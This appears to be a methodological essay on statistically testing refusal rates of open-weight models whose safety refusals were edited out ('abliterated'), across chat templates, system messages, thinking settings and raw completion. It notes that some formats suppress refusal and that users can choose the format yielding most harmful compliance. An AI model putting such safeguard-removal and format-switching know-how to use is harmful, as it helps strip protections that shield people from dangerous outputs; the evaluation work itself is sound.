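Running the same prompts in both formats removes the differences between prompts from the comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, recommends analyzing differences question by question when comparing two models, and the same method works for one model in two formats. Here is an invented result for 100 prompts.

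| | Refused with plain labels | Not refused with plain labels |
|---|---|---|
| Refused under official template | 30 | 12 |
| Not refused under official template | 2 | 56 |

The model refused 42 prompts under the official template and 32 with plain labels. On 86 prompts the format made no difference, so the test depends on the other 14. If neither format tended to produce more refusals, each of the 14 would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, is

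2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.013

This is the exact McNemar test, which Young used to compare models. Treating the results as two unrelated sets of 100 prompts would give a p-value of about 0.14 and miss the effect. The estimated difference is 10 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 17.

Some prompts will switch between refusal and compliance even when the format stays the same. When Abliterlitics ran one adapter twice with thinking on, the results differed on 3.5% of 400 requests, or about 14. So 14 changed results aren't evidence of a format effect by themselves, but they are if far more change in one direction than in the other. Running one format twice shows how much change to expect from repetition alone.

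Testing more formats creates more chances for a false positive. Five formats make ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. Tests that share prompts aren't independent, but the problem remains. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalyzed a ranking of nine language models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were not significant after correction for the 36 possible comparisons. The simplest correction for ten comparisons lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, so the p-value of 0.013 would no longer be significant. A tester who planned only one comparison doesn't need the correction, but should have stated that plan before testing.

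Testing 100 prompts in five formats does not produce 500 independent observations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles a similar problem, several paraphrases of one question, by resampling whole questions. If a model never refuses in any of the five formats, pooling the 500 responses gives an upper bound of 0.6%, which is too low. To say with 95% confidence that the refusal rate is below a limit in all five formats, a tester can calculate a 99% upper bound for each format, which is 4.5% when there are no refusals in 100 prompts.

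A non-significant difference doesn't show that two formats are equivalent. Suppose 100 prompts are run under both formats and 10 change outcome, 6 in one direction and 4 in the other. The p-value is 0.75, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference in refusal rate runs from about −4 to +8 points. To claim that an edit carries over from one format to the other, the tester should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole interval lies within that margin.

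### Reporting the worst format or the average

A tester who tries several formats can report the highest refusal rate, the lowest or the average. *State of What Art?* (2024), a study of how rewording an instruction affects test scores, argues that the choice should depend on the purpose of the test. It recommends the best score for developers who will build one fixed instruction into an application, and the average for judging how well a model handles varied wording. The two can differ greatly. On a rhyming task, the two models with the highest best scores both reached 0.74 with their best instruction but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15.

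Which format is the worst case for refusal depends on the purpose of the test. A red team that needs an answer to every prompt should look at the highest refusal rate among the formats it will use. Researchers comparing removal methods would learn more from the average and spread across formats, because one unusual format could decide a comparison of worst cases. For someone assessing misuse, the worst case is the format with the most harmful compliance, since a determined user can choose it. The format with the least refusal may be a different one, because its outputs may be gibberish.

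The choice of template also affects estimates of dangerous capability. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* describes software that compares models before and after their safeguards are removed. The software, which is designed for chat formats, multiplies a model's accuracy on hazardous questions by its rate of compliance. In the paper's tests, this product grew with model size in Llama 3 models whose safeguards had been removed. If a model with 60% accuracy complied with 40% of requests in one format and 80% in another, its score would double from 24% to 48% with no change in knowledge.

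Rates alone can also hide which requests a model refuses. Suppose an edited model refuses 10 of 100 requests in each of two formats. If it refuses the same ten in both, switching formats doesn't avoid any refusals. If the two sets don't overlap, the model accepts every request in at least one format, which is enough for a user who can try both. But someone who needs the model to answer reliably in either format has a problem with 20 requests. The highest, lowest and average rates are 10% in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the results for individual prompts.

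The highest of several measured rates tends to be higher than the true rate for that format. If the true rate is 5% in each of five formats, and each is tested on a separate sample of 100 prompts, the highest result will average between 7% and 8%. The lowest will tend to be too low for the same reason. *State of What Art?* advises developers who pick the best instruction to confirm it on new examples, and testers who single out a format should do the same.

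Limited compute needn't prevent a broad test. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) presents PromptEval, a statistical method that shares information between templates and questions to estimate the distribution of scores across 100 prompt templates, using one to four times the compute needed to test one. But its main test used MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and templates that varied the wording of the prompt. Sharing information might hide the one unusual format in which refusals return, so I would be wary of using PromptEval to find the worst case.

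### Is the official format enough?

Testing only the official format is reasonable. Most people probably use an edited model through software that applies the supplied template automatically, so a refusal rate measured with that template describes their experience better than an average that gives raw completion equal weight. A common format also makes models easier to compare and avoids many unreadable responses, which are hard to score. Testing many formats also gives a careless or partisan tester more results to choose from.

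Anyone who has the weights can run them in any format, so a test under one template cannot establish that refusal has been fully removed. This limitation matters for misuse, because the people of most concern have a reason to try other formats. It matters less to someone choosing a model for ordinary use.

The official format may itself be two formats if the template has a thinking switch. One Gemma 4 12B release refused in the format with thinking on. A participant in *coder3101 heretic variants of QAT Gemma4* who cites this case suspects that the problem affects only small models that leave thinking off by default, but offers no test. igorls reports no genuine refusals in 100 prompts on the card of a related model, *gemma-4-12B-it-heretic-GGUF*, and advises using it with thinking off. Stating the recommended thinking setting beside the refusal count is a simple improvement.

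A rarely used format can have a large effect on the overall refusal rate. Suppose 95% of requests arrive in the official format, where the model refuses 2%, and the other 5% arrive in a format where it refuses 60%. The overall rate is 4.9%, more than twice the official figure. These shares are invented, and measured shares would make the defense of single-template testing stronger.

On balance, the result under the official chat template should be the headline result. A test under that template can show that refusal fell and roughly how much refusal users should expect if they keep the same settings. It can't justify a claim that leaves out the template.

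### What internal evidence adds

Inspecting the weights, unlike testing responses, can establish facts that hold under every format, such as whether a downloaded file contains the edit and whether the edit reached every matrix its maker intended to change. Measuring internal activations in a new format can also suggest where to test next, for instance if harmful and harmless requests still differ strongly along a direction that the edit didn't remove.

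The card by hotdogs shows both the value and the limits of such checks. Its maker changed all 131 matrices that write to the model's residual stream. In the five edited matrices listed, the component along the refusal direction had been reduced to a fifth of its original strength and reversed in sign, as intended. The model still refused 39 of 100 harmful prompts.

In an earlier trial, the maker removed the direction exactly, which should eliminate it under every format, yet the model refused about 40% of 20 prompts. The interval is wide, from 22% to 61%, but well above zero, so the model must have had another way to refuse. This is unsurprising because models can encode harmfulness separately from refusal and may have several refusal directions.

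Internal signals also depend on the format. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) studied the original Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B models on questions about hazardous knowledge. An instruction to answer with just a letter sharply reduced a proxy measure of refusal, whether the instruction was in the system message or the user's turn. Describing the question as multiple choice without asking for a letter did not. In Llama, disabling certain attention heads made the model much less likely to give the correct letter and brought the refusal signal back, so the format had suppressed refusal without removing it. The signal didn't return in Qwen, so this explanation may not apply there. Still, a weak refusal signal in one format is poor evidence of how strong the signal will be in another.

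Some internal measurements have little to do with refusal. hotdogs takes a KL divergence of 0.0001 as confirmation that the edit removed most of the refusal direction. That figure means the edit barely changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts, and an edit that did nothing would score zero. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to refusal. In Abliterlitics' comparison, a version with changes to 12 of 666 weight matrices and other parameter blocks complied with 89.8% of harmful requests, while one with 144 changed complied with 60.8%.

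### A minimal test

A basic test could run the original and edited weights in six formats. The baseline is the official template with no system message and thinking off.

| Format | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None |
| Neutral system message | Adds general instructions that don't mention safety |
| Safety system message | Adds instructions to avoid harmful content |
| Thinking on | Uses the developer's own switch, if there is one |
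| Altered role labels | Replaces the speaker labels and keeps the other markers |
| Raw completion | Removes the whole template |

Both models should receive the same 300 harmful prompts, from at least two sources that the maker did not use for the edit, and 100 harmless prompts to show whether a format breaks the model generally. Testing both models in all six formats makes 4,800 responses. If a model refuses none of the 300 harmful prompts, the upper bound on its refusal rate is 1.0% for a single format, or 1.6% for all six at once. Abliterlitics generated 5,200 responses in about 13 hours on one consumer graphics card, although runs with thinking explicitly on took two to three hours per model instead of about one. Repeating the baseline for the edited model would add 400 responses and give an estimate of how much results vary between identical runs.

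The tester should settle the scoring rules, including those for failures to answer and deflections, before looking at any results. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) shows how much the rule for deflections can matter. Removing one component of the refusal direction at a late layer of Gemma 2 9B reduced open refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%, but another 15% of responses changed the subject or reframed the request. The refusal rate therefore fell by 10 points if deflections count as refusals, and by 25 if they don't.

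Young recommends that audits of refusal removal use at least two automatic judges, with humans checking about 100 responses on which the judges disagree and 50 on which they agree. If the error rate among the disagreements is near 10%, a sample of 100 would estimate it to within about six percentage points. Young also recommends repeating the search for the edit with different random seeds, which matters for claims about a removal method but isn't needed to test one published file. Young notes that the audit would not cover reasoning modes, and it also doesn't call for varying the chat template or system message, a gap the six formats would fill.

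For each format, the tester should report both models' refusal rates with intervals, the effect of the edit, and the paired difference from the baseline. The tester should also share the result for every prompt with other testers, along with the records described earlier. If refusal appears to return in one format, the tester should read those responses and repeat the comparison on new prompts before attributing the change to the template.
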